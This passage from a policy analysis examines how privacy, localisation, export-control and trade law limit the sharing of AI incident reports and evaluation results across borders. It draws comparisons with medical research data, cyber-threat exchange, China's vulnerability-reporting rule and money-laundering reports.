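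The new law lets the government set conditions on giving personal data to a foreign state, its agencies or bodies it controls. Those conditions would apply to a pool run by the British institute but might not apply to one run by an independent charity. CERT-In has cooperation agreements with several foreign counterparts, but these concern cybersecurity, so they would cover an AI failure only if it was also a cyber incident.

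### How much of each record can travel

Once staff have removed identifying details, they can send four of the seven fields in the hospital report to a pool from any of the four countries without anyone's permission: the time, the model version, the description and the remedy. Of the five fields in the evaluation result, only the score can be sent as freely, and only after the model's release.

The cause may be hard to learn even within one country. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information the provider needs. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) observes that the Act does not specify this information in more detail, and that the need to protect trade secrets adds to the uncertainty. The German firm might therefore lack a full explanation to send abroad.

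Five of the twelve fields can cross borders freely. Privacy or localisation law is the main obstacle for only one, the logs, while secrecy, contracts or export controls restrict the other six. If all four governments repealed their localisation and privacy laws, medical confidentiality would still cover the logs, and the evaluation result could be shared little more widely than it is now. China is a partial exception, because repeal would also end its reviews of important data and its ban on giving stored data to foreign enforcement bodies.

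Counting fields can understate the effect of privacy law, because an outside investigator may need the logs to check the rest of the hospital report. It also understates the effect if hospitals lack staff who can separate the fields correctly, or do not trust the result enough to send it.

The table assumes that a company or evaluator sends each field to a confidential pool with no enforcement powers. "Free" means the sender needs no permission, "conditional" means it needs a contract, consent or an exception, and "barred" means it needs an official's approval or a licence. If the recipient were a foreign enforcement body, every entry in the Chinese column would be "barred".

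| Field | EU | China | United States | India | What would remain without localisation and privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital report** | | | | | |
| Time | Free | Free | Free | Free | Nothing |
| Model version | Free | Free | Free | Free | Nothing, if the version is public |
| Description without names | Free | Free | Free | Free | Nothing |
| Logs | Conditional | Conditional; barred from 10,000 patients or for critical infrastructure | Conditional; barred if sold in bulk to a listed country | Conditional | Medical confidentiality |
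| Security flaw | Free for repair; otherwise conditional | Barred before publication | Free for repair; otherwise conditional | Free for repair; otherwise conditional | Export control |
| Cause | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Trade secrecy |
| Remedy | Free | Free | Free | Free | Nothing |
| **Evaluation result** | | | | | |
| Score after release | Free | Free | Free | Free | Contract with the developer, if it covers scores |
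| Test questions | Conditional; barred if they teach a controlled attack | Conditional; barred if important data | Conditional; barred if they teach a controlled attack | Conditional; barred if they teach a controlled attack | Export control, state secrecy |
| Transcripts | Conditional; barred if they show a controlled attack | Conditional; barred if important data | Conditional; barred if they show a controlled attack | Conditional; barred if they show a controlled attack | Export control, contract |
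| Method of drawing out the capability | Conditional | Conditional; barred if important data | Conditional | Conditional | Export control, contract |
| Model access details | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Trade secrecy, contract |

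## What trade agreements protect, and why they mostly miss regulators' exchanges

A law that requires a hospital to keep its logs in the country may break a trade agreement. In these agreements, governments promise not to restrict certain transfers of data, and one government can challenge another for breaking the promise. But the promises mainly protect transfers that companies make in the course of business. They don't give a regulator the right to send records to a foreign counterpart or receive records from one.

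### The WTO's services agreement and its exceptions

The oldest relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has applied to WTO members since 1995 and has no article on data localisation. It covers a data law only if the law affects trade in services. Its duties to open markets and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones apply only to services that a country has listed. A country that listed data processing and then barred suppliers from processing customers' data abroad might break the agreement. An annex on telecommunications is more relevant to incident reports, because it requires members to let foreign suppliers of listed services move information across borders over public networks, including messages within a company.

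The exceptions in Article XIV let a government defend a restriction as necessary to protect public order or human life and health, or to enforce otherwise lawful rules on privacy, safety or fraud. To judge necessity, WTO panels weigh the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the amount of trade it restricts. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure that protects people equally well. Even a necessary measure fails if the government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or uses it as a disguised restriction on trade.

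A dispute about online gambling shows how these tests work. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against remote betting, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had promised to open this market. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it could not show that it also applied the ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was too little to make the United States open the market.

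A separate exception lets a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019, on an almost identical clause for trade in goods, that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The GATS also does not require a member to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, or to supply confidential information whose disclosure would harm companies' legitimate commercial interests. A government that refused to send a frontier developer's incident reports abroad could cite both of these provisions.

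### Agreements that address data directly

The CPTPP is a trade pact among Pacific countries, including Japan, Canada, Australia and Viet Nam. Britain joined in 2024. Its chapter on *Electronic Commerce* requires members to allow transfers of information, including personal information, when they are "for the conduct of the business of a covered person". A covered person is an investor from another member, its investment in the country, or a service supplier from a member. The definition excludes financial institutions, so these rules do not cover a bank's report on a failed AI system. Another article bars members from requiring covered persons to use local servers as a condition of doing business.

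A member may depart from both articles to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective", a term the chapter does not define. Under conditions much like those in the GATS, the measure must not be a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and it must not restrict transfers or the location of servers more than the objective requires. Members can also exempt measures in advance by listing them in the agreement's reservations. A country that reserved health services might keep a rule on hospital data without having to justify it.

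The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) is stricter. Under its text, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), a restriction on transfers must be "necessary" to achieve the objective. Under a footnote, a measure fails if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border and thereby puts another member's suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The article on servers has no public-policy exception of its own, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which draw on the GATS. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes these rules, notes that the USMCA also drops the CPTPP's recognition that members may have their own regulatory requirements for data.

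RCEP, whose members include China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asian countries, imposes a similar duty but leaves much more to each government. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) sets RCEP's article on data transfers beside the CPTPP's. Under RCEP, the government that restricts data decides for itself whether the restriction is necessary, although it still may not discriminate arbitrarily. Other members may not dispute a measure that the government considers necessary for its essential security interests. In any case, RCEP's dispute settlement system does not cover the e-commerce chapter.

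The EU prefers to ban a list of specific practices. Under its data protocol with Japan, in force since 2024, neither party may require data to be stored or processed locally, prohibit its storage in the other's territory, or require government approval before each transfer. These bans leave EU privacy law largely unaffected, because the EU's agreements allow any measure to protect personal data as long as the law offers ways to transfer data under generally applicable conditions. The GDPR does this through standard contractual clauses, which any company can use.

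| Agreement | Duty to allow transfers | Limits on local-server rules | Who decides whether a restriction is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATS | Only for listed services | Only for listed services | WTO panel |
| CPTPP | Yes, for business | Yes, with a public-policy exception | Panel, unless the government invokes security |
| USMCA | Yes, for business | Yes, with only general exceptions | Panel, unless the government invokes security |
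| RCEP | Yes, for business | Yes, with broad exceptions | The government that imposes it |
| EU–Japan protocol | Yes, through a list of banned practices | Yes | Panel, but privacy law has a broad exception |

### A report that a subsidiary cannot send to its parent

Suppose a Japanese company sells a booking agent like the one in the invented hospital case through a subsidiary in another CPTPP country. That country's law requires suppliers to keep all records of AI failures in hospitals on local servers and forbids sending copies abroad. The agent fails as it did in Germany, and the subsidiary wants to send a report and the logs to its parent in Tokyo, whose engineers could find the fault.

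The subsidiary is a covered person because it is a Japanese investment, and repairing a product is part of its business. The ban on sending copies therefore conflicts with the article on transfers, and the storage rule conflicts with the article on servers. A local hospital with no foreign owner would have a weaker claim, since the chapter mainly protects foreign companies.

The government would probably defend the law as protecting patients' privacy, a legitimate objective. A panel would then look for discrimination. If domestic software firms could send similar logs to a foreign cloud provider just by notifying officials, the government would struggle to explain why a Japanese subsidiary could not. It could lose on this point even if restricting the logs were necessary, as the United States did over horse racing.

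The panel would also ask whether the law restricts more than privacy requires. The answer could differ by field. The model version, the remedy and a description without names reveal nothing about patients, so a ban on sending them goes further than necessary. The logs are harder to judge. Japan could propose that the parent sign a contract to protect the logs, or that the subsidiary replace names with codes. The government would need to explain why these alternatives would protect patients less well. It might succeed if the logs described rare illnesses or if it could not enforce the contract in Japan.

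If the government said it had passed the law for national security, Japan would face a much harder case, because the CPTPP's security exception lets each member judge for itself what is necessary. Japan could still use the CPTPP if both countries also belonged to RCEP. But China and Japan share only RCEP, and the same ban between them would be almost impossible to challenge.

Winning the case would help the subsidiary only slowly. The company could not bring it alone, so it would have to persuade the Japanese government to bring it. In the meantime it would have to obey the local law, since a company usually cannot rely on a trade agreement in a domestic court. A ruling could eventually make the country change its law for future transfers, but the engineers in Tokyo need the logs within days.

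These rules could also limit good privacy laws. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* uses Canada as its example and concludes that the country's commitments could make future data protection policies ineffective. Weaker protection could discourage hospitals from reporting.

### Why exchanges between regulators fall outside

The CPTPP's e-commerce chapter does not apply to "information held or processed by or on behalf of a Party" (a member government), or to measures related to that information. Kilic and Israel, in *TPP ecommerce chapter analysis*, give the example of health data that governments collect. The USMCA's digital trade chapter has the same exclusion, except in its article on open government data. DFAT's *Digital Trade* shows that the digital trade chapter the EU negotiated with Australia also has the exclusion.

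An incident report can therefore lose the protection of trade law when a company files it with a regulator. The agreements still limit how far a government can stop the company from sending its own copy abroad, because that copy is business information. But the regulator's copy is government information, so if a law forbids the regulator to send it abroad, no article on data flows applies, even if the ban is unnecessary or discriminatory. The exclusion also covers measures on collecting government information, so a country could require developers to file reports only on a domestic government server.

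The hypothetical evaluation result has no protection because the British institute is part of the government. A private evaluator that tests a model for its developer has a stronger claim to protection, since it supplies a service and sends the results in the course of business. But if a government hires the same evaluator, the exclusion applies because the evaluator processes the results on the government's behalf.

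| Who sends a safety record to whom | Do the CPTPP's articles on data protect it? |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary to its foreign parent | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Private evaluator to a foreign developer that hired it | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Company to a foreign regulator whose rules require the report | Probably, because following those rules is part of doing business there |
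| Company to a voluntary international pool | Unclear, because the company may gain nothing commercially |
| State-run hospital to a pool | Probably not, if the government holds the hospital's records |
| Regulator to a foreign regulator | No |
| Government test institute to a foreign institute | No |

The voluntary pool is the least settled of these cases. A software firm could argue that the transfer is part of its business because it contributes reports to learn about faults in its own products. A charity that sends reports for research would find that argument harder to make.

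Even where the articles protect a transfer, they only limit what governments may forbid. They do not require a company to report anything or a regulator to reply to a foreign request.

Some agreements encourage governments to share information on cyberattacks. USMCA members "shall endeavor" to strengthen existing ways of cooperating against malicious intrusions and code, and to use them to respond swiftly to incidents and share information. That promise is very hard to enforce, and the CPTPP only recognises the importance of such cooperation. The Hugging Face breach might fall under the USMCA's clause, but an AI agent mixing up letters by mistake would not.

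The clause on cyberattacks is in tension with the exclusion for government information, because much of what national cybersecurity teams know is government information. The UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement (FTA) Chapter 14* has a neater exclusion. It applies only to four named articles, on data flows, server location, source code and encryption, so it does not affect commitments to cooperate elsewhere in the chapter.

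### Source code and AI audits

Several trade agreements also limit when governments may demand software code, which could affect AI audits. Under the USMCA, a member may not require a company from another member to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The CPTPP's version covers only source code, not algorithms, and applies only to mass-market software that is not used for critical infrastructure.

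Supporters see these clauses as protection against governments that make foreign firms give up their technology. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation* notes that US officials had identified demands for source code as part of forced technology transfer in China. Critics fear that the clauses also protect dangerous products. According to The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, the USMCA's version could impede the three countries' efforts to regulate AI.

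An exception in the USMCA article is a response to the critics. It allows a regulator or court to require a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote preserves the code's status as a trade secret.

The scope of the exception therefore depends largely on the word "specific". A regulator that wanted to know why the booking agent had attached the wrong files could demand the code for that investigation. A law that required every developer to deposit its code before selling any AI model would be harder to defend, although the government could argue that it examines each model separately. The exception also names the regulator as the recipient and does not mention foreign counterparts, so the regulator would need separate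 authority to show them the code.

The critics' concern is more serious for deep audits than for sharing safety records. A hospital can report what an agent did, and an evaluator can measure a model's hacking skills, without seeing any source code. An investigator who needs to study the model itself may care more about its weights than its source code, and neither agreement states whether weights count as source code or an algorithm. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from the trade-compliance association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible outcome of the current review. A side letter that protected weights like source code would limit auditors' access more than the present text clearly does.

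Governments can also avoid the clauses when they buy AI systems, because both chapters exclude government procurement. A public hospital could require a foreign supplier, as a condition of its contract, to provide access to code or report incidents promptly.

### Few rulings and weaker support

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a data localisation law, and no CPTPP or USMCA panel appears to have interpreted those agreements' articles on data. The gambling case is the closest precedent, though it concerned a ban on a service rather than on moving data. The rules may still have an effect without rulings, since a government may drop a draft law after a trading partner complains. But localisation measures multiplied while these agreements were in force, so any deterrent effect has been limited.

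A losing government can also stall a WTO case by appealing, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019.

In October 2023, the United States told the WTO's e-commerce negotiators that it no longer backed proposals on data flows, localisation and source code, because it wanted to leave room for debate at home about regulating technology. *How AI can enable cross-border data sharing in a fragmenting world* (Candelon, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls the change on localisation highly symbolic and argues that policymakers need data from abroad to monitor the safety of generative AI. The proposed WTO rules, however, were about commerce.

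Negotiators settled on the text of an agreement on electronic commerce in July 2024, after five years of talks. It covers matters such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and customs duties, but it neither requires countries to allow data transfers nor bans localisation. The WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024) acknowledges that the text left out "some issues of importance to digital trade". The United States was one of nine participants that did not join the statement.

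In March 2026 a group of WTO members decided to put the agreement into effect among themselves, because the full membership had not reached the consensus needed to add it to WTO rules. According to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), the group had 66 members, which accounted for about 70% of global trade. It has since grown to 67 and includes China, the EU, Japan and Britain but not the United States or India. The United States stayed out partly because of the agreement's exceptions for security and personal data, according to the trade reporter D. Ravi Kanth.

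The agreement takes effect once 45 members have accepted it, under the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so 18 more would be enough. Participants hope to reach 45 by mid-2027, according to World Trade Scanner's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon*. In late 2026, Switzerland was still holding a public consultation, which runs until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *WTO*.

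The group's dispute with other members has meanwhile moved to procedure. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States insisted that the pact was not a WTO agreement. India asked on what basis the group could use WTO institutions. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at a meeting in October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to receive countries' acceptances, while the EU defended her. The meeting ended without decisions. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* notes that the members' older agreement not to tax electronic transmissions had also lapsed by then.

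For safety records, the most useful part of the new pact is probably the line that allows members to cooperate on data exchange and "product safety risk warning" as part of easing cross-border e-commerce. If members treated an AI agent as a product, they could use this line to start talks about warnings. But cooperation is optional, and the pact excludes most government information. It also excludes services that governments supply in the exercise of their authority, which probably include the British institute's tests.

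The USMCA still has its stronger rules, but its future is less certain. On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to renew it in its current form (Van Dyk (2026), *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement remains in force until 2036, subject to yearly review (Mendoza (2026), *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). In early December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the three countries might reach an interim deal around the coming G20 summit (EconoTimes (2026), *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*). ICPA found no published US or Mexican proposal to rewrite the digital chapter.

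### What trade law could still do

The strongest trade rules on data flows do not cover the transfers that matter most for frontier AI. The United States appears to have no trade agreement with the EU, Britain or China that includes articles on data flows. When the German software firm in the invented case wants to send logs to the American developer, the GATS is the only agreement that might help it. Transfers between American and Canadian companies are much better protected, but that protection does not help the two countries' regulators exchange files.

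Trade negotiators could write rules for safety records, and some proposals are a step towards this. PECC (2025), an Asia-Pacific economic cooperation body, suggests expanding the CPTPP's e-commerce chapter to cover data-sharing and AI governance. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement already encourages regulators to cooperate on AI, according to Tan (2025) in *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed it in 2020, and South Korea joined later. These four members could add a common incident form or a contact point for urgent warnings without first agreeing on every rule about commercial data. However, the agreement doesn't require regulators to cooperate on AI, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

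ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) proposes extending the agreement's digital chapter to AI and security, and suggests that the chapter could also align the three countries' export controls. Stricter common controls might keep attack methods away from hostile states, but they could also make it harder for evaluators to send test questions outside North America. ITIF would also narrow the procurement exclusion so that governments could require local storage only for classified or similarly sensitive information. Government contractors might then no longer have to store some records locally, but the separate exclusion for government information would remain.

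The WTO pact will take longer. If it takes effect in mid-2027, its members must review it by mid-2029 and may negotiate on the omitted issues before then. Five years of talks produced no duty on data flows, so a government that wants to exchange AI incident reports in 2027 has little reason to wait for one.

Regulators can start exchanging records without these agreements. Because the data articles exclude government information, governments that pool their records can admit trusted countries and refuse others without breaking the articles' rules against discrimination.

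## Shared data that transfer restrictions held back: medical research and cyber threats

Medical researchers and network security teams share data without selling it, so their experience is a closer test of the fragmentation view than trade figures are. Transfer restrictions have affected both groups in three ways. The law bans some exchanges. It allows others, but they are delayed while lawyers look for a valid route. People also abandon exchanges that may have been lawful, because they cannot tell and fear a fine. Clear official guidance may be enough to resolve that uncertainty, but only lawmakers can lift a ban.

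### Why US government scientists could not sign the standard contracts

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Many of its projects combine records from European and American patients, because one country rarely has enough patients with a rare disease to study it. Researchers replace the names with codes, but the GDPR normally still treats such records as personal data. No adequacy decision covers a US federal agency, so European institutes needed another legal basis for sending the records, usually the European Commission's standard contractual clauses.

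NIH could not sign the EU's standard contractual clauses. According to *Navigating international data transfers under GDPR*, a 2021 briefing for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) by Robert Eiss, NIH's contact for researchers affected by the GDPR, the clauses require a recipient to accept the jurisdiction of foreign courts, give patients a way to sue, indemnify others against losses and let a foreign body audit its data systems. A US federal agency has sovereign immunity, which means that nobody can sue it unless Congress has agreed, and an official cannot waive that immunity. *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), by the European academy networks ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, adds that archive laws outside Europe may oblige an agency to keep records that the contract would make it delete. The parties may not change the wording of the clauses, so NIH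 and its partners could not remove the ones that caused these conflicts.

Companies and private American universities could sign, so public science had more difficulty than commercial science. *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers outside of the European Union* (Bentzen, Castro and colleagues, 2021) calls this result counterintuitive.

International organisations have a similar problem, because most of them are immune from national courts. The GDPR also counts sending data to an international organisation as a transfer abroad, even if its offices are in Europe. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency is in Lyon, but Bentzen and colleagues report that it could not receive research data from the European studies it works with. The OECD, based in Paris, could face the same obstacle if it ran a pool of AI incident reports and collected logs with patients' names.

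Public bodies can also write their own agreement, as audit and securities regulators have done. But according to Bentzen and colleagues, the European guidelines for these agreements again require terms that conflict with US federal law. The obstacle was also partly a lack of effort on the European side, since Eiss says NIH's European counterparts were not pursuing an agreement.

### How many studies stopped

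Eiss (2020) wrote in *Nature* that the GDPR had stalled at least 40 clinical and observational studies. Bentzen and colleagues describe them as studies of cancer risks that researchers had "suspended or delayed". The figure does not separate studies that later resumed from those that never did.

The academies' figure is much larger but less well supported. In their summary, they say that more than 5,000 joint projects between NIH and European countries "were affected" in 2019, and news reports repeated this. But in the body of the report, 5,000 is roughly the number of all such projects under way. The academies concede that they do not know how many involved sharing data, though they think the proportion is "probably high". In another chapter, they attribute the 5,000 projects to the National Cancer Institute, which is only one part of NIH. Each time, they cite the same presentation, which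 Eiss gave at a seminar in November 2019. The estimate is therefore a count of projects that might have been affected, and nobody checked how many were.

If all 40 studies were among the 5,000, they would make up less than 1% of the total. The real share was probably higher, since 40 was a minimum and covered only cancer. But both numbers come from an official of an agency that wanted the rules changed. The academies also did not compare NIH's European projects with its projects elsewhere, which could have shown how many would have stalled even without the rules.

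Individual cases are better evidence, and they show all three effects:

- **Banned in practice.** Doctors at NIH's own hospital could not obtain European donor samples from a bone marrow network for patients with otherwise untreatable cancers. European contributions to a consortium of more than 60 long-running cancer studies largely came to a standstill.
- **Delayed.** Denmark's Statens Serum Institut halted transfers to NIH for a long-standing diabetes project. Finland's public health institute resumed a 20-year diabetes partnership with NIH in autumn 2020, more than two years after the GDPR took effect.
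- **Abandoned out of doubt.** The academies warn that fear of breaking the rules may lead researchers to drop projects, shrink them or never start them. They give no count, and a project that nobody proposed leaves no record to count.

Doubt about what the law allowed also caused delays. NIH's *GDPR*, a 2019 post, attributes them to cautious readings of the law just after France fined Google €50 million. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, complained that the wording was "sufficiently vague" that lawyers often could not agree on it, according to Times Higher Education's *US researchers see EU privacy rules as brake on collaboration*. The EU had restricted transfers since 1995, and the Finnish partnership had run under the older law for years, so the GDPR's much larger fines may have mattered as much as any change in what the law allowed.

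Finland's solution is hard to copy. It relied on the GDPR's exception for important reasons of public interest, which the European Data Protection Board does not accept for large, systematic transfers. As of October 2021, NIH had concluded no other agreement of this kind.

Other groups switched from sharing patients' data to sharing results. In the International Genomics of Alzheimer's Project, each team runs the same analysis on its own patients, and the project then combines the summaries. This kept the collaboration going, but Eiss regards it as slower, more expensive and scientifically poorer, because the teams can answer only the questions they agreed on beforehand.

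### What defenders of the GDPR reply

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rejected the charge in January 2020. "There is no evidence that the GDPR itself hampers genuine scientific research," it wrote in *A Preliminary Opinion on data protection and scientific research*. It pointed out that the law gives researchers special freedoms, such as reusing data collected for another purpose. It saw a bigger barrier in technology companies' refusal to let outsiders study their data. People who evaluate AI models often make the same complaint.

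This reply mostly concerns research inside Europe. The special freedoms do not remove the conditions on sending data abroad, which caused NIH's problem. The EDPS also made the statement before Eiss's article was published, though it cited an earlier report in *Science* that some researchers considered the law a serious impediment. It added that more time was needed to see how the research rules worked in practice.

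A stronger defence of European privacy law is that US law is arguably as much to blame for the stalled studies. European law requires that patients can go to court if someone abroad misuses their records, and US law would not let them sue NIH. Bentzen and colleagues, who want more sharing, also ask the United States to give foreign patients enforceable rights.

Patients' trust also matters. The academies cite a review that found wide public support for sharing health data, provided researchers keep it confidential. They also cite a survey in 22 countries in which relatively few people were willing to donate their own data, particularly if many organisations would use it. Weaker rules might therefore have released data from existing studies but made it harder to recruit patients for new ones.

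### What later changes fixed

In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which had let certified American companies receive European data. The court also required anyone using the standard clauses to check whether surveillance laws in the destination country would undermine the protections in those clauses. According to Liss, Peloquin and colleagues (2021), the ruling "sharply limited" the flow of clinical research data to the United States. The Commission issued new standard clauses in 2021, but Bentzen and colleagues found that they still conflicted with US federal law.

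The EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 restored the transfer route for certified companies. The United States gave Europeans new protection against surveillance, which applies whichever legal tool the sender uses. A European hospital can therefore now send data to a private American university with less legal checking. Neither change removed NIH's immunity. In 2024 Science Europe, an association of major research funders and institutes, was still complaining that the GDPR hindered global research, according to Research Professional News' *GDPR still causing many challenges for global research* (2024).

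The European Data Protection Board took two further steps in 2026. It approved the first European certification seal that recipients abroad can use for transfers, as it announced after its *118th Plenary meeting*. Eiss had argued in 2021 that certification was not feasible for government bodies, so the seal will probably help private laboratories more than NIH. In April the Board published draft guidance, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, which lets researchers ask patients for broad consent to a whole area of research and explains when they may keep data for longer. It adds no new rules for transfers, as the law firm Baker Botts observes in *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research*.

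Eight years after the GDPR took effect, there is less doubt about its transfer rules and private institutions have more ways to transfer data, but US federal agencies still face the same obstacle. Since April 2025, the United States has also had its own ban, under which NIH denies institutions in China, Russia and four other countries access to its controlled-access databases of patient data.

### Would localisation weaken cyber defence?

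Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, whose argument about India and the EU is part of the fragmentation view, also tried to assess systematically how localisation would affect an organisation's defences against cyberattacks.

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo started from ISO 27002, a widely used international standard whose 2013 edition sorts security measures into 14 groups of controls. For each group, they asked what would happen if a law stopped personal data from leaving a country. Under EU law, personal data can include usernames, device identifiers and the internet addresses of computers. They concluded that 13 of the 14 groups would be less effective. The exception is physical security, such as locks on server rooms, because it is local.

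Some of the predicted harms are serious. A company's security staff in the United States would be unable to read the activity logs of its European offices, so they might miss an intruder who moved from one office to another. After a break-in, foreign investigators would be unable to examine the evidence. Other predicted harms are minor by comparison. For example, staff management counts as impaired partly because a manager abroad would be unable to see which employees had completed their security training. The total of 13 gives the missing logs and training records equal weight.

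Swire and Kennedy-Mayo analysed rules and did not measure attacks, losses or response times before and after any law. They acknowledge that a measure can both help and harm. Extra backup copies, for example, protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal from. Because they assumed outright bans, their total does not apply to a law that requires only a local copy or allows transfers under a contract.

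Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also draw on about 200 comments that companies, associations and others sent to the European Data Protection Board in 2020 on its draft guidance about transfers. About a quarter of the comments expressed concern that the guidance would lead to localisation in practice. They note that the comments are not a random sample of expert opinion. In a more concrete example, an enforcement case, Portugal's privacy regulator ordered a government agency to stop using security services from Cloudflare, an American company.

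Apart from the fear of foreign surveillance, they consider three counterarguments:

- **Local industry.** Localisation may help domestic security firms grow. They reply that attackers would target the country while its firms caught up, and that small countries might never catch up.
- **Size.** A very large market can support good services of its own. They accept that China, which depends little on foreign security firms, may lose less than other countries.
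- **Technology.** New methods allow computers to analyse encrypted data without revealing it. They agree that this could reduce the harm, but found little use of it so far.

The reply about local industry is persuasive for a small country that suddenly bans foreign services, but less so for the EU, which has its own large security firms and allows many transfers. The loss from fragmented threat data is harder to dismiss, because, as Swire and Kennedy-Mayo point out, defenders who can use data from only one country will have more trouble telling a real attack from random noise. A country that counts AI incident reports on its own has the same trouble telling a real pattern from chance.

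Both the paper and its sequel have links to industry. Swire is senior counsel at a law firm, and Microsoft helped fund the research. In 2024 he and Kennedy-Mayo published the sequel in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, tracing how localisation would hamper defenders against particular methods of attack. Three of their four co-authors worked for CrowdStrike, which sells security services that rely on combining customers' data across borders. Such firms have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but they also know better than most how defenders use data, and these links do not refute the analysis. Nobody has yet tested the conclusion against records of actual attacks.

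Of the three effects, the Portuguese order is an actual ban, while most of the others are predictions. In the rest of the EU, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo mainly describe companies that might give up transfers and keep data at home because the rules are uncertain.

### China's rule on software flaws

China's 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities is a clearer case of a ban. It lets people who find an unpublished flaw send details abroad only to the product's maker. Since September of that year, companies have also had to report security flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The ministry passes the reports on to other parts of the Chinese state.

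In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that software around the world relied on, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The rule's exception for makers allowed this. But the ministry learned of the flaw only about two weeks later, and it suspended its security partnership with the company for six months for not reporting the flaw promptly. The suspension gave other Chinese companies reason to tell the state first.

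Chinese researchers still report flaws to makers, and Microsoft credits them with finding many in its products. But the rule has affected what the state knows and what foreigners are willing to share. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule was probably why Chinese state hackers were using more unpublished flaws. This was an inference from timing, since outsiders cannot see which reports reached the hackers. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code in advance to security firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those firms now receive a written description when the fix is released.

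The rule thus bans some exchanges, delays others until publication and has led at least one foreign company to withhold information in response. Similarly, if one member of an AI pool had a law requiring it to pass every record to its security services, other members might stop contributing descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, even though their own laws allowed them to.

### Money-laundering reports

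Banks report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, and most countries forbid them to reveal that they have. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wants banks to share information about laundering risks among their own branches, but secrecy and privacy laws in some countries prevent this. American banks generally may not show these reports to their branches abroad. Congress ordered a pilot programme for such sharing in a law that took effect in 2021, but excluded branches in China and Russia.

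More than 170 national financial intelligence units belong to the Egmont Group, whose members exchange information under common principles and bilateral agreements. A report that a bank may not send to its foreign branch can therefore still help an investigator in that branch's country, although a request through two government offices takes longer. The units exchange this information even though it includes names, which are the main thing that money-laundering investigators need but which an AI incident report could usually leave out.

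### Which features an AI incident pool would share

Three features seem to have made exchanges difficult: the data identified people, users needed it in raw form, and no binding agreement covered the transfer. Different parts of an AI pool have different combinations of these features.

| Data | Identifies people? | Needed in raw form? | Agreement or law made for the exchange? | Main effect of restrictions |
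|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' records for NIH | Yes, through codes | Yes, for most studies | No | Ban in practice, delay, some doubt |
| Cyber-threat data from the EU | Often | Usually | Partly, but privacy rules still apply | Mostly predicted; doubt |
| Unpublished software flaws from China | No | Yes | No | Ban, except to the maker |
| Suspicious payment reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, between governments | Ban for banks, delay for governments |
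| AI incident report without names | No | No | No | Probably little |
| Logs of an AI incident | Often | Yes, to check the cause | No | Probably like patients' records |
| Test questions and attack methods | Rarely | Yes | No | Probably like software flaws |

The logs in the hypothetical hospital case have all three features. If a US federal agency ran the pool, the German hospital would face the same obstacle as the European institutes that worked with NIH. Certified companies could still receive the data, so the developer that caused the fault might see the evidence while the American regulator did not, unless the developer passed it on.

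A report without names is more like the summaries in the Alzheimer's project. Members of a pool could each count the failures that followed a certain model update and share only the totals, but someone would first have to suspect the update. Narrative reports are more flexible because an analyst can reread them with a new question in mind.

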